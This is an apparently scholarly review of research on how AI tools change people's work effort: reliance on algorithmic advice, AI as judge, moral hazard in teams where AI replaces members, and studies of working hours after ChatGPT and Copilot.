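Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues (2024), in *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, studied almost 1,500 people who estimated prices with an algorithm's advice. Performance pay and tournaments each made people rely on the advice more than fixed pay did.

An earlier summary of the same experiment, *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, contrasts it with studies from 1986 and 1990 in which financial incentives seemed to undermine the benefits of an algorithm, because people worked harder on their own judgement instead of relying on it. Both results fit the rule above. Higher stakes push people towards whichever source they believe is more accurate, so the effect of incentives depends on how much they trust the algorithm compared with their own judgement.

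Most research on AI advice never varies pay, so it can't show how pay affects workers' effort when they have AI. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies, published up to November 2023, in which online workers made decisions with AI. Only 52 mentioned a bonus, and researchers mostly set the amounts by rule of thumb. Only 12 discussed how pay might have affected the results. Results differed among the few studies that varied pay. One found that rewards affected how much people over-relied on AI, while another found that the amount at stake made no difference to trust over the small range it tested.

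Kaur and colleagues conclude that no single pay scheme suits every study, and they ask researchers to decide what behaviour they want to encourage and to report how they set the pay. When a study pays everyone the same flat fee, $R$ is close to zero, so the measured rate of reliance may mostly reflect whether accepting the AI's answer is less trouble than thinking. Workers with more at stake could behave quite differently.

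### When an evaluator can see who relied on AI

Reputation is also an incentive. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 American freelancers on Upwork, an online job marketplace, to sort 50 blurred pictures into 16 categories for $10. For each picture, the worker chose a category and then saw the answer of an AI that was right 85 percent of the time. If the two answers differed, she could keep hers or switch to the AI's.

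Workers knew that a human resources specialist would score them and that 30 percent would get a second job at double the pay. For a third of the workers, the specialist saw only how accurate their final answers were. For the rest, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Almog told all the workers what the specialist would see and that the specialist had instructions to favour whoever was likely to be most accurate on the same task with the same AI. Workers who believed this had no reason to hide their use of the AI.

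| | Switching hidden | Switching visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, share of all pictures | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched, share of pictures where the AI disagreed | 64% | 56% |
| Seconds spent on the first choice | 21.3 | 23.4 |
| First choice correct | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Final answer correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Workers switched less when the specialist could see them switch, and their final answers were less accurate. They also seem to have worked a little harder, spending about two seconds longer on their first choice, though this difference is significant only at the 10 percent level. Their first choices were not significantly more accurate.

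The workers whose switching was visible kept their own answers more often, but they did not get better at telling good advice from bad. Almog took the results of the workers whose switching was hidden and cancelled 14 percent of their switches at random. Their average gain from the AI fell from 23.8 to 20.4 percentage points, almost the same as the 20.3 points gained by the workers whose switching was visible.

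Almog then let workers choose whether a sentence in their public feedback would praise their effort, their skill or their confidence in their own judgement. Of the workers whose AI use would stay hidden, 12 percent chose confidence, compared with 26 percent of those who had learned that the feedback would also show whether they used AI more than average. Almog concludes that workers fear heavy use of AI will make them look unsure of themselves. Telling workers that the specialist already knew about their strong records on the platform made no difference.

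Their fear was reasonable. Almog asked 93 returning workers to score other workers' results, and paid them according to how accurate the people they favoured were. An extra percentage point of accuracy raised a person's score by about 1 point, while an extra percentage point of switching to the AI's answer lowered it by 0.36. In Almog's model, a worker who expects this penalty switches only when she is less than 49 percent sure of her own answer, although the AI is right 85 percent of the time. The evaluators may have penalized switching because someone who reached the same accuracy with fewer switches probably made better first choices, rather than out of prejudice against AI. They might value that skill even though the next job came with the same AI.

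No worker in this experiment was as accurate alone as the AI, so any incentive to disagree with it was likely to do harm. Where workers know things that the AI does not, making their reliance on it visible could help. But an employer who wants careful work would learn more from planting errors and checking whether workers catch them than from recording how often they agree with the AI.

### When the AI is the judge

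AI can also affect effort by assessing the work. In *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,491 American volunteers to write fundraising messages for a food bank. They told some that people would rate their message and others that an AI would. They also offered some volunteers up to a dollar depending on the rating, plus $10 for writing one of the 20 best messages.

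Performance pay raised average writing time by about 42 seconds with human judges, from just under five minutes, and by about 26 seconds with an AI judge. It did not close the gap in writing time between the two kinds of judge. Among volunteers who cared less about food shortages, an AI judge reduced writing time by 36 seconds without performance pay and 40 seconds with it. More committed volunteers wrote for about as long under either kind of judge.

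Volunteers thought the AI would be worse at recognising a good message, and this belief explained about a quarter of the drop in effort among the less committed. Telling them that the AI would look for sympathetic and relatable messages didn't help. The effect on message quality was small and uncertain, partly because quality had little to do with writing time. An extra 162 seconds of writing went with a rating only 0.08 standard deviations higher.

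In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 people a dollar for each picture caption that ranked in the top 30 percent. Those who expected ChatGPT to grade their captions wrote longer ones than those who expected a human grader (251 characters versus 229) but spent less time on each (85 seconds versus 94). At any given length, their captions were also somewhat worse. An employer might still prefer the AI, because grading all the captions cost $11.67 with AI and $6,480 with graduate students.

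### Whether a person did the work

In the captioning experiment, about 20 percent of the people who expected an AI grader also pasted in text from elsewhere, compared with about 10 percent of those who didn't. This points to a problem for any experiment that measures effort online, because participants may not have done the work themselves.

In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 language models eight tasks that economists use to measure how hard people work. On average, the models solved 100 percent of the additions, 98 percent of the puzzles that require finding two numbers that add up to 10, 94 percent of the letter codes and 90 percent of the number sequences. They read 77 percent of the distorted text correctly. They did much worse at copying strings of symbols (37 percent), counting zeros in a grid (27 percent) and solving small sudokus (25 percent).

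A person who picked the best model for each task would have averaged 93 percent. At 25 cents per correct answer, someone who cheated by having GPT-5.4 do 20 rounds of a task would keep an average of $3.92 after paying for the model.

Even the hard tasks may become easier for AI. Belotti and colleagues tested models released up to March 2026 and marked an answer wrong if the model needed more than 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 words), including its reasoning. Newer models without that limit would probably do better, especially on sudoku.

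Promising the models 50 cents per correct answer made no difference to their accuracy, which stayed between 68 and 69 percent. Belotti and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers vary the pay to tell people from machines, since only people should respond to it. This would detect a fully automated participant, but not a person who decides task by task whether to ask a chatbot. Han and Yi found that stronger pay made people use AI more and raised their scores, so in an unsupervised study secret AI use could look exactly like people working harder for more pay. Belotti and colleagues also suggest looking for signs of learning and tiredness over repeated rounds, but this has a similar weakness if people use a chatbot only once they get tired.

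Some of the experiments are more exposed to this problem than others. Han and Yi's participants worked on laboratory computers, which made it difficult to use other tools secretly. Almog's freelancers worked at home, but their first choices were right only about 55 percent of the time, so few of them can have had much help from a good image model. The writing experiments are the most exposed. Almog and colleagues cite an estimate that about 30 percent of people used a language model for a summarising task on Prolific, the platform where both they and Abel's team recruited. Abel's less committed volunteers may therefore have saved some of their time by having a chatbot write for them. Their effort would still have fallen, but the cause could be easier access to a substitute as well as discouragement at having an AI judge.

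## Effort in teams where AI does some members' work

Many people are paid for a joint result, such as a winning bid, and nobody outside the team can tell who contributed what. Each member then makes the whole of her own effort herself but gets only part of the gain from it. Bengt Holmström analysed this problem long before AI tools arrived, and models of teams in which AI does part of the work start from his analysis.

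### Splitting a joint result

Suppose two consultants write a bid together and split the fee. Careful work by either one adds 10 to the fee, but neither finds the effort worthwhile for less than 6. If both work carefully, the fee is 20 and each comes out 4 ahead. But each gets only 5 of the 10 she adds, so she does better by coasting, whatever the other does. As a result, both coast and earn nothing.

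Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that an outsider can solve this problem. Suppose an owner pays each consultant 9 if the fee is 20 and nothing if it is lower. A consultant who coasts now loses 9 and saves only 6. The consultants would struggle to run this scheme themselves, because after a poor bid they would have 10 to share and no reason to give it away. Holmström concluded that firms whose owners are partly separate from their workers have an advantage over partnerships.

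Under this scheme, a consultant who expects the other to coast will coast too, because she can't reach 20 alone. Rasmusen (1987) also found in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* that such schemes don't generally produce the best level of effort when members dislike risk.

Suppose an AI takes over one consultant's part and always adds its 10. If the remaining consultant still receives half the fee, working earns her only 5 more for an effort of 6, so she coasts. If she receives the whole fee, she works. Her work adds the same amount to the fee whatever her colleague does, so the AI affects her effort only by changing her share. This is no longer true when one person's work is useless without another's.

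### Seeing a colleague work

Suppose a researcher collects the figures for a bid, a writer turns them into text, and the bid wins only if both parts are good. Careful work always produces a good part, but it takes effort that each of them considers as bad as losing 3 in pay. Careless work produces a good part half the time. The employer sees only whether the bid wins, and pays only if it does.

If neither can see what the other does, each needs pay of 6. Careful work then leaves 3, and coasting also leaves 3 on average, because the bid wins half the time. (As before, a worker who is indifferent chooses careful work.)

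Now suppose the writer can see whether the researcher worked carefully. If the researcher coasted, the bid can win at most half the time, so careful writing would leave the writer nothing on average, while coasting would leave 1.5 because the bid would still win a quarter of the time. The writer therefore coasts whenever the researcher does. The researcher knows that coasting would cut the chance of winning from 1 to one quarter, and so works carefully for 4 instead of 6. In general, Winter (2006) shows in *Co-location and Incentives* that if careless work succeeds with probability $\alpha$ and careful work costs $c$, the first worker's pay falls from $c/(1-\alpha)$ to $c/(1-\alpha^2)$.

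If an editor joins the end of the line, the employer must offer the researcher 3.43, the writer 4 and the editor 6. The total is 13.43, compared with 18 if nobody could see anyone else's effort. Each person needs to see only the effort of the person before them, because when one person coasts, the next one coasts too, and so on down the line. Winter proves that no other arrangement of who sees whom is cheaper for the employer.

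The result depends on the tasks being complements. If one good part were enough to win the bid, a writer who saw the researcher making little effort would have more reason to work, and the researcher could safely leave the job to the writer. *Transparency and incentives among peers* (Winter, 2010), the published version of the paper, therefore favours teams whose members handle different stages of one product over teams whose members all do the same step.

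### Which colleague the AI should replace

*Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* extends Winter's model of workers who act in sequence by letting the employer give one job to an AI. The AI never shirks and costs the employer 3, the same as the cost of a person's effort. Workers can't tell whether a person or the AI did the previous stage.

Replacing the editor, who earns 6, with AI saves the employer only 0.43. It would save 3 if the other workers' pay stayed the same, but the writer now knows that the last stage will be good whatever happens, so coasting would win the bid half the time instead of a quarter. The writer must therefore be paid 6 instead of 4, and the researcher 4 instead of 3.43.

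| What the AI does | Researcher's pay | Writer's pay | Editor's pay | Average total cost, including the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.43 | 4 | 6 | 13.43 |
| Always edits | 4 | 6 | n/a | 13 |
| Always researches | n/a | 4 | 6 | 13 |
| Always writes | 6 | n/a | 6 | 15 |
| Researches 45% of bids, edits the other 55% | 4 | 4.90 | 6 | 12.80 |

Replacing the writer with AI is worse than using no AI, because the AI would write well even after poor research. The editor would see good work and keep working hard, so the researcher's coasting would no longer lead the editor to coast.

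The cheapest arrangement uses the AI for research on some bids and editing on others. If the AI edits every bid instead of researching every bid, the employer saves 2 on the researcher and editor but pays the writer 2 more. If it edits half the bids and researches the other half, the employer saves 1 and pays the writer only 0.80 more, because the writer's pay rises slowly at first and then faster. The model implies that in the cheapest arrangement for any three-person line of this kind, the middle worker keeps the whole job and the last worker is at least as likely to lose work as the first. An employer could do this by using the AI on some projects or shifts and not others.

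The people who remain earn more per bid only because the AI makes coasting more tempting. If the employer kept the writer's pay at 4, the writer would gain 1 by working carefully and 1.55 by coasting. Averaged over all bids and after the cost of effort, the writer's gain from the job rises from 1 to 1.90 and the researcher's rises from 0.43 to 0.55. The editor's gain falls from 3 to 1.35 because the editor works on fewer than half of the bids.

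The employer can sometimes do best by leaving the AI idle on some bids. Suppose the bid always loses if none of the three works, and wins 10, 40 or 100 percent of the time if one, two or three of them do. The researcher then needs to be paid only 3, exactly the cost of the effort, so replacing the researcher saves nothing. By my calculation, the employer should have the AI edit about 55 percent of bids and do nothing on the rest.

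An AI that did its part only when the previous worker had made an effort would be even better for the employer. It could replace the editor on every bid without weakening anyone's incentives, and the total cost would fall to 10.43. In an office, this might be a tool that stops when it receives poor input instead of silently fixing it.

### When AI does part of each job

In a version of the same model, the AI does a share $x$ of one worker's task. This lowers the worker's cost of effort to $(1-x)c$, which could reduce what the employer has to pay, but it also makes coasting harder to detect. If the worker coasts, the task still looks finished with probability $x$, and everyone further down the line keeps working.

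Let $T$ be the worker's total pay for a success, $p$ the chance of success when everyone works, and $\zeta$ the lower chance when the next worker notices the coasting. The worker chooses careful work if

$$pT - (1-x)c \;\ge\; x\,pT + (1-x)\,\zeta T$$

Subtracting $x\,pT$ from both sides leaves a factor of $1-x$ in every term. It cancels, so

$$T \ge \frac{c}{p-\zeta}$$

The total pay a worker needs, $T$, stays the same when AI does a share $x$ of the task. Because the worker does less, pay per unit of work rises to $T/(1-x)$. For example, an editor who needs 6 in total still needs 6 when AI does half the editing, which is a rate of 12 per full task.

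Earlier workers need a stronger incentive to work, because their slacking off is now less likely to disrupt the whole line. The next table shows what happens when the AI does half of one person's job, at a cost of 1.5.

| Whose job the AI half does | Researcher's pay | Writer's pay | Editor's pay | Total cost, including the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 3.43 | 4 | 6 | 13.43 |
| Researcher's | 3.43 | 4 | 6 | 14.93 |
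| Writer's | 4.36 | 4 | 6 | 15.86 |
| Editor's | 3.69 | 4.80 | 6 | 15.99 |

In the model, even a free AI would not lower anyone's pay, so employers do best to automate a whole job or none of it. This result rests on a narrow view of assistance, in which the AI never improves a careful worker's output, though better output is the main reason to buy most tools. The next worker in the model also sees only the finished piece, whereas a version history that separated the AI's passages from a colleague's would make coasting easier to spot.

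### How a weak tool can end effort

In *Collaborating with GenAI*, Taitler and Ben-Porat (2025) study teams whose members receive fixed shares of a joint result and can all use AI for free. In one of their examples, two workers each receive 30 percent of a project's value and the manager keeps the rest. The project is worth $8\sqrt{e_1}\sqrt{e_2}$, where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the workers' efforts, each between 0 and 1. The AI is useless for the first worker's task but adds 0.2 to the second worker's effort.

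| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| First worker's effort | 1 | 1 |
| Second worker's effort | 0.25 | 0 |
| Value of the project | 4 | 3.58 |
| First worker's payoff | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Second worker's payoff | 0.53 | 1.07 |
| Manager's payoff | 1.60 | 1.43 |

The second worker stops working because the AI supplies the first bit of input, which is worth the most. The project loses 0.42 in value, but the second worker saves 0.67 in effort, so the combined payoff of the two workers and the manager rises. The first worker and the manager are worse off, however, because they share the loss in project value without saving any effort.

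Taitler and Ben-Porat also prove that an almost useless tool can take a worker from full effort to none. In their example, a project is worth $4e_1\sqrt{e_2}$, where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the first and second workers' efforts, and each worker receives a quarter of that value. The first worker's effort costs nothing, and the second worker's costs $\sqrt{e_2}$. Without AI, when the first worker gives full effort, the second worker's share equals the cost at every level of effort. Suppose the second worker then gets a tool that, used alone, achieves 1 percent of what full effort would. After subtracting the cost of effort, the second worker gets 0.01 by doing nothing and 0.00005 by giving full effort. The second worker therefore stops working, and the project's value falls from 4 to 0.04.

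In this proof, only one of the two workers stops working. A whole team can stop if both workers have the second worker's costs and the same tool. Each is then best off making no effort, regardless of what the other does, and the project's value falls to 0.0004.

The collapse needs several unusual assumptions together:

- Without AI, the second worker is exactly indifferent between full effort and none, and the model assumes that workers settle on the outcome that is best for everyone.
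- The first bit of effort is the most burdensome, whereas most models assume that effort gets harder as a worker does more.
- Nobody adjusts the shares. Raising the second worker's share from 25 to 25.3 percent would restore full effort.

The result is therefore a warning that a tool's usefulness says little about its effect on effort, not a forecast for ordinary teams.

Replacing one worker with AI can also lead the remaining workers to stop working. In another of their examples, two workers each receive 40 percent of a project worth 2.77, and the manager keeps 0.55. The project is worth only about a quarter more with the second worker than with AI doing that worker's part. If the manager replaced the second worker and the first kept working, the manager would receive 1.34. But the first worker's share would fall from 1.11 to 0.89, which is less than the effort costs, so the first worker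 would stop and the project would be worth nothing.

In 10,000 simulated teams of twelve whose members' contributions multiply, the manager's best choice was to keep ten or more people in about 70 percent of teams and nobody in most of the others. Keeping a number in between was rarely best.

In both models, AI weakens the remaining workers' effort, but for opposite reasons. In the line of workers, the AI is so dependable that coasting does less damage. In Taitler and Ben-Porat's example, the AI is worse than the colleague it replaces, so good work earns less.

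### Making adverts with a person or an AI

Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, compared human and AI partners. In October 2024 they recruited 2,234 Americans online to make adverts for a think tank's annual report. They randomly assigned 976 of them to a human partner and 1,258 to an AI agent based on GPT-4o. Each pair had 40 minutes in a shared workspace with a chat window. The AI could write and edit text, choose or generate images and send messages, but it could not submit adverts. Participants did not learn whether their partner was human or AI until afterwards.

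Participants made 11,024 adverts. Those with an AI partner submitted about 5.8 each, 50 percent more than the average of about 3.9 for those with a human partner. But a pair of humans submitted about 7.6 together, so a person with an AI produced about a quarter less than two people.

The experiment had no group of people working alone, so it can't show how much of the 5.8 came from the AI. The human pairs also had to agree before they submitted an advert, which may have slowed them.

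| | Difference with an AI partner |
|---|---|
| Messages sent | 56% more |
| Direct edits to the text | 73% fewer |
| Share of text the partner wrote | 58%, compared with 50% |
| Share of messages about the task | 9 points higher |
| Share of social or emotional messages | 11 points lower |
| Rating of the text, out of 7 | 0.32 higher |
| Rating of the image, out of 7 | 0.14 lower |

People with an AI partner also edited images more often, and their adverts had more similar text. Their text may have been rated higher partly because human pairs left more headlines and descriptions blank, since the raters judged whether the text was "present" as well as whether it was clear and engaging.

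Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the adverts on the social network X and got 7,546 clicks. Adverts from the two kinds of team did about equally well on clicks, cost per click and reading time. The finding that the images were weaker may also be out of date, because the study used AI from 2024.

In Ju and Aral's experiment, people with an AI partner typed far less but wrote many more instructions, so some of their effort moved from writing to directing. The experiment doesn't show that an AI partner makes people try less. The one hint of lower effort is that, among people with an AI partner, those who left all the text to it submitted about 1.4 fewer adverts than those who left none. Ju and Aral suggest that they may have been less engaged, but people chose how much to delegate, so the gap could reflect other differences between them.

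Pay can't have mattered much. Participants received \$9 and a chance of a \$100 prize, but only two won, so the prizes averaged about 9 cents per person. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how people share effort when they have a real stake in a joint result.

The experiment casts doubt on the line-of-workers model's assumption that people can't tell an AI's work from a colleague's. Asked afterwards, 94.5 percent of those with an AI partner identified it correctly, though this figure counts people who chose the middle of the scale as correct. *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* cites a 2025 experiment in which people spotted AI group members only 31 percent of the time. An AI is probably easier to recognize in a chat than from a finished document. If workers can tell, the employer saves nothing by moving the AI around, and the lowest cost in the example is 13 instead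 of 12.80.

### An automated teammate in a video game

Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2025), in *Super Mario Meets AI*, studied teams that had to coordinate from moment to moment. Kogut described the experiment in a Harvard Business Review interview, *When AI Teammates Come On Board* (2024). In the experiment, 110 two-person teams played 12 rounds of a Nintendo game in which players collect ingredients for a recipe. Two teams shared a screen and had to avoid getting in each other's way. After six rounds, the game's built-in computer player replaced one member of some teams.

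Playing alone, the computer player collected 7.5 ingredients per round, compared with 6.4 for the average person, and only 3 percent of participants beat it. Yet in the first round after it replaced a member of some teams, those teams collected 8 percent fewer ingredients than teams that had kept both members. The gap halved over the next four rounds and disappeared in the last round.

The all-human teams that shared a screen with an automated team also did worse at first. In surveys, people with an automated teammate reported less sociability, and Kogut says this lowered their motivation, effort and trust. The whole team earned bonuses for doing well, but 84 percent of respondents preferred a human teammate. Weaker players suffered most, while teams with highly skilled players collected slightly more after the computer player joined.

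The loss of effort is less certain than the loss of performance because effort was self-reported. The drop in performance also faded within six one-minute rounds, so it looks more like a temporary effect of learning a new partner's habits than a lasting fall in effort.

A partner that can hold a conversation may affect motivation differently. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, by Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, describes a field experiment in which professionals who used generative AI reported more positive emotions. The researchers suggest that the AI can fill part of a teammate's social and motivational role. However, people who feel better about their work don't necessarily work harder, and neither this result nor the game's surveys measured effort directly.

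## Working hours, pace and scope of work after AI arrives

An AI tool can reduce the effort each task takes, but people may still work more because they take on more tasks. Most experiments so far have followed people through one kind of task, such as judging job applications or making adverts, so they can't show whether the working week gets longer or shorter. That depends on what workers and employers do with the time a tool saves.

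### How easier tasks can add up to more work

Suppose the recruiter reads 24 applications a day at 10 minutes each, which takes her 4 hours. If a tool cuts the reading time to 5 minutes and she still gets 24 applications, she saves 2 hours. But if her firm advertises more widely because screening is faster, and 60 people apply a day, she reads for 5 hours. Her total effort has then risen by a quarter, even though her effort per application has halved.

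Suppose each task takes $t$ hours and the number of tasks people want done is proportional to $t^{-\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly demand responds when a task takes less time. Total hours are then proportional to $t^{1-\varepsilon}$. If a tool halves $t$, hours fall by 29 percent when $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, stay the same when it is 1, and rise by 41 percent when it is 1.5. The economist William Stanley Jevons made the same argument about coal in 1865, predicting that more efficient engines would increase demand for it.

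Employers can also raise output targets. Suppose an analyst writes 10 reports a week at 4 hours each, and AI cuts the time per report to 2.5 hours. If her employer raises the target to 16 reports, she works 40 hours again. A colleague with the same target who saves only one hour per report has to work 48. Workers who expect higher targets therefore have a reason to hide how much time AI saves them, like the workers who hold back from training an AI that their firm could use to cut their pay.

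Workers may also choose to fill the time AI saves with other work. The freelance analyst, whose working day was fixed, did this when AI helped with only one of her two reports.

### Pay that rises with output

When workers become more productive, their employer may want to pay them to work harder. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1987 paper *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* gives a model for working out how much harder. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of that model to explain why AI might lengthen the working day.

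A worker who puts in effort $e$ produces $me$ plus noise. Here $m$ is her productivity, and the noise is good or bad luck with variance $\sigma^2$. The employer sees her output but not her effort, and pays her a fixed amount $s$ plus a share $\beta$ of the output. Effort costs her $ke^2/2$. She also dislikes uncertain pay, which is as bad for her as losing $r\beta^2\sigma^2/2$, where $r$ is her risk aversion. Her payoff is

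$$s + \beta m e - \frac{k e^2}{2} - \frac{r\beta^2\sigma^2}{2}$$

and she chooses $e = \beta m/k$. A larger share makes her work harder, but it also ties more of her pay to luck, and the employer has to make up for that with a higher $s$. The employer sets $s$ just high enough for her to take the job, and so in effect pays for both her effort and her risk. The most profitable share is the one that maximises $me - ke^2/2 - r\beta^2\sigma^2/2$, which is

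$$\beta = \frac{m^2}{m^2 + rk\sigma^2}$$

The table compares a tool that doubles the worker's productivity with one that doesn't change it but lets the employer measure her work more precisely. All values in the table use $k = r = 1$ and an outside option of 0 for the worker.

| | No AI ($m=1$, $\sigma^2=1$) | More productive ($m=2$, $\sigma^2=1$) | Better measured ($m=1$, $\sigma^2=0.25$) |
|---|---|---|---|
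| Worker's share of output | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Effort | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Average output | 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Average pay | 0.25 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Employer's profit | 0.25 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Worker's payoff after effort and risk | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both tools raise the worker's effort and pay, but neither makes her better off. The extra pay only compensates her for working harder and, with the first tool, for taking more risk.

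The two tools work differently if the employer leaves the share at 0.5. The more productive worker then raises her effort to 1, because each unit of it now earns her twice as much. The better-measured worker doesn't change her effort at all. Precise measurement matters only because it makes a larger share less risky for her, so it has no effect until the employer ties more of her pay to what it measures. (People may also respond to the measuring itself, as the volunteers did who spent less time on their messages when an AI was the judge.)

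Jiang and colleagues leave $m$ out of their printed formula for the share. With $m$ included, doubling productivity would still raise effort, but only to 1 instead of 1.6.

In this model, output rises with effort without limit, so any tool that makes effort more productive makes the worker try harder. The analyst's research tool had the opposite effect because there was a limit to how good her reports could be. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, a tool that adds a fixed amount to output regardless of effort doesn't change how hard the worker tries. If AI instead made her effort less valuable, reducing $m$ to 0.5, her effort would fall to 0.1.

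The outside option also has no effect on effort here, since the employer covers it through $s$. Jiang and colleagues therefore consider a more general version in which people who are better off want more free time. Only workers with good alternatives can then take part of the gain from AI as leisure. This gives them three predictions to test. Hours should rise more where AI makes workers more productive, where it improves monitoring, and where workers have little bargaining power.

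### American time diaries

Jiang and colleagues test these predictions with the American Time Use Survey, in which the Bureau of Labor Statistics asks people to account for the previous day in 15-minute steps. Their sample covers 124,385 working-age people from 2004 to 2023 and excludes the technology sector. Each person fills in one diary, and the researchers multiply that day's hours by seven to get weekly hours.

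One study of ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022, compares about 8,100 diaries from 2022 and 2023. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks ChatGPT could help with, as judged by a language model. Between the two years, weekly hours rose by 3.75 more in an occupation three quarters of the way up the ranking than in one a quarter of the way up. That is more than a tenth of the survey's average of 35.2 hours a week. Leisure fell by 3.85 hours. The estimated rise in hours is uncertain, with a range of about 0.9 to 6.6.

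For the full period from 2004, they measure an occupation's AI exposure by how closely its tasks resemble recent AI patents. The same step up the exposure ranking is associated with 2.25 more working hours a week when they compare different occupations, and 1.15 more when they compare each occupation only with itself over time. The extra working time came out of activities such as relaxing and travelling, while screen time hardly changed.

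The productivity test separates patents that would help people do a job from patents that would replace them. A step up the ranking by how much AI helps is associated with 2.8 more hours of work a week, or 1.3 more within the same occupation. Hourly wages are about 17 percent higher across occupations, but only about 2 percent higher within the same occupation. Most of the wage gap therefore reflects the fact that AI patents resemble jobs that already paid well.

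To study monitoring, the researchers look at 65 occupations that people could do from home when the pandemic began in 2020. Afterwards, employees in jobs where AI surveillance is more useful worked 2.2 hours a week longer than those in jobs where it is less useful. The self-employed, who have no boss to watch them, showed no such difference, but they make up only about a tenth of the survey. The result fits the model, but the pandemic changed desk jobs in many ways, and the researchers measure how useful surveillance would be in a job, not whether any employer used it.

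The increase in hours was smaller where workers were likely to have more bargaining power. Where vacancies in an occupation were plentiful relative to the number of people employed in it, the extra hours disappeared, with a slightly negative estimate. Elsewhere, the same step up the ranking went with about 2 extra hours. The effect was also roughly half as large where many firms competed to hire as it was elsewhere. Glassdoor reviews are also consistent with workers earning more but gaining little. In more exposed occupations, pay was about $800 a year higher, but ratings for overall satisfaction and work-life balance were each about 0.025 points lower on a five-point scale, a very small difference.

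The main weakness is that none of these measures includes AI use. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 41 percent of Danish workers in exposed occupations had used ChatGPT at work by the end of 2023. Suppose, generously, that the share of AI users in America was 40 percentage points higher in the more exposed occupation than in the less exposed one. If AI caused the 3.75 extra hours and only users worked longer, each user must have worked more than nine extra hours a week. That is hard to believe for a tool that most of them had only just started to use. AI might also have lengthened the hours of colleagues who didn't use it, but it seems more likely that something else changed for desk jobs between 2022 and 2023.

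The sample also includes unemployed people if they had a recent occupation, so a rise in employment would look like longer hours. Leaving them out doesn't change the long-run result much. The diaries end in 2023, before most firms had bought AI tools for their staff, so any effect of wide use would appear only in later data.

### Studies that record who used AI

The earliest controlled evidence came from single tasks. Noy and Zhang's 2023 writing experiment gave professionals a set number of documents to finish, so it couldn't show what they would have done at work with the time ChatGPT saved them.

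Dillon and colleagues studied 7,137 workers doing their regular jobs at 66 large firms. Between September 2023 and October 2024, the firms randomly gave some of these workers access to Microsoft's Copilot, which puts a language model inside email, meeting and word-processing software. Microsoft ran the trial and employs three of the four researchers. The researchers tracked what workers did in this software but could not see the content of their emails, meetings or documents.

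| Per week | Average before | Effect of having access | Effect of regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours on email | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Hours on email outside working hours | 2.2 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Email conversations answered | 13.6 | no clear change | no clear change |
| Hours in online meetings | 5.2 | no clear change | no clear change |
| Hours in Word | 1.6 | no clear change | no clear change |
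| Documents completed | 0.76 | no clear change | no clear change |

Regular use means using Copilot in at least half of the weeks. People answered about as many emails as before in less time. Evening and weekend email also fell, though only by about 18 minutes a week for the average person with access, which suggests that the working day got shorter rather than longer.

Dillon and colleagues offer two reasons why email time fell and meeting time didn't. The first is demand. People have only so many emails to answer, but they may hold more meetings if AI makes meetings more useful. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion report on the trial, gives the example of brainstorming sessions that people would otherwise not have held. The second is coordination. Anyone can change how they handle their own inbox, but shortening a meeting takes everyone's agreement, and the typical participant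 had only one close colleague with Copilot. The researchers lean towards the second reason because the kinds of meeting people attended hardly changed. However, people with more colleagues on Copilot didn't behave differently, perhaps because even in those teams only 37 percent of colleagues had it on average.

The trial data don't show where the saved time went. Time in Word and in meetings didn't rise by enough to account for it, so people may have spent it in other software, thinking or talking to colleagues, or gone home early. The researchers count nearly four extra hours a week of "concentration time" for regular users, but this only means blocks of at least half an hour without email. The saving may also be smaller than it looks, because the software counts email time from when people open messages and may miss time spent reading Copilot's summaries of long exchanges instead.

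For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including teachers, accountants and software developers. They linked the answers to official records of each person's earnings and hours up to December 2024. People who used chatbots had no larger change in earnings or recorded hours than similar people who didn't. The estimates rule out average effects above 2 percent, or about 45 minutes in a 37-hour week. They found no effect on earnings even among people who used chatbots every day or said they saved more than an hour a day.

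Comparing users with non-users would miss an effect that lengthened both groups' hours. There is no sign of such an effect, since the 11 occupations' combined share of all hours worked in Denmark was a steady 20 percent before and after chatbots arrived. A more serious gap is that official records probably miss unpaid evening work, where salaried staff would be most likely to put in extra effort.

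An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), reports that the saving was also small, averaging 2.8 percent of users' working time, or about an hour a week. Trials in the same occupations had often found gains of more than 15 percent. The researchers attribute the difference to the trials' focus on the occupations with the most to gain and to weaker support in many real workplaces. They also estimate that only 3 to 7 percent of the productivity gain reached workers' pay. In Holmström and Milgrom's terms, these workers receive almost no share of what they add, so the tool gives them little financial reason to work harder.

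In the survey, 85 percent of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks in their jobs, about 30 percent said they spent more time on the same tasks, and fewer than 10 percent said they took more breaks or leisure (people could give more than one answer). Most users, then, moved effort from one part of the job to another within the same hours.

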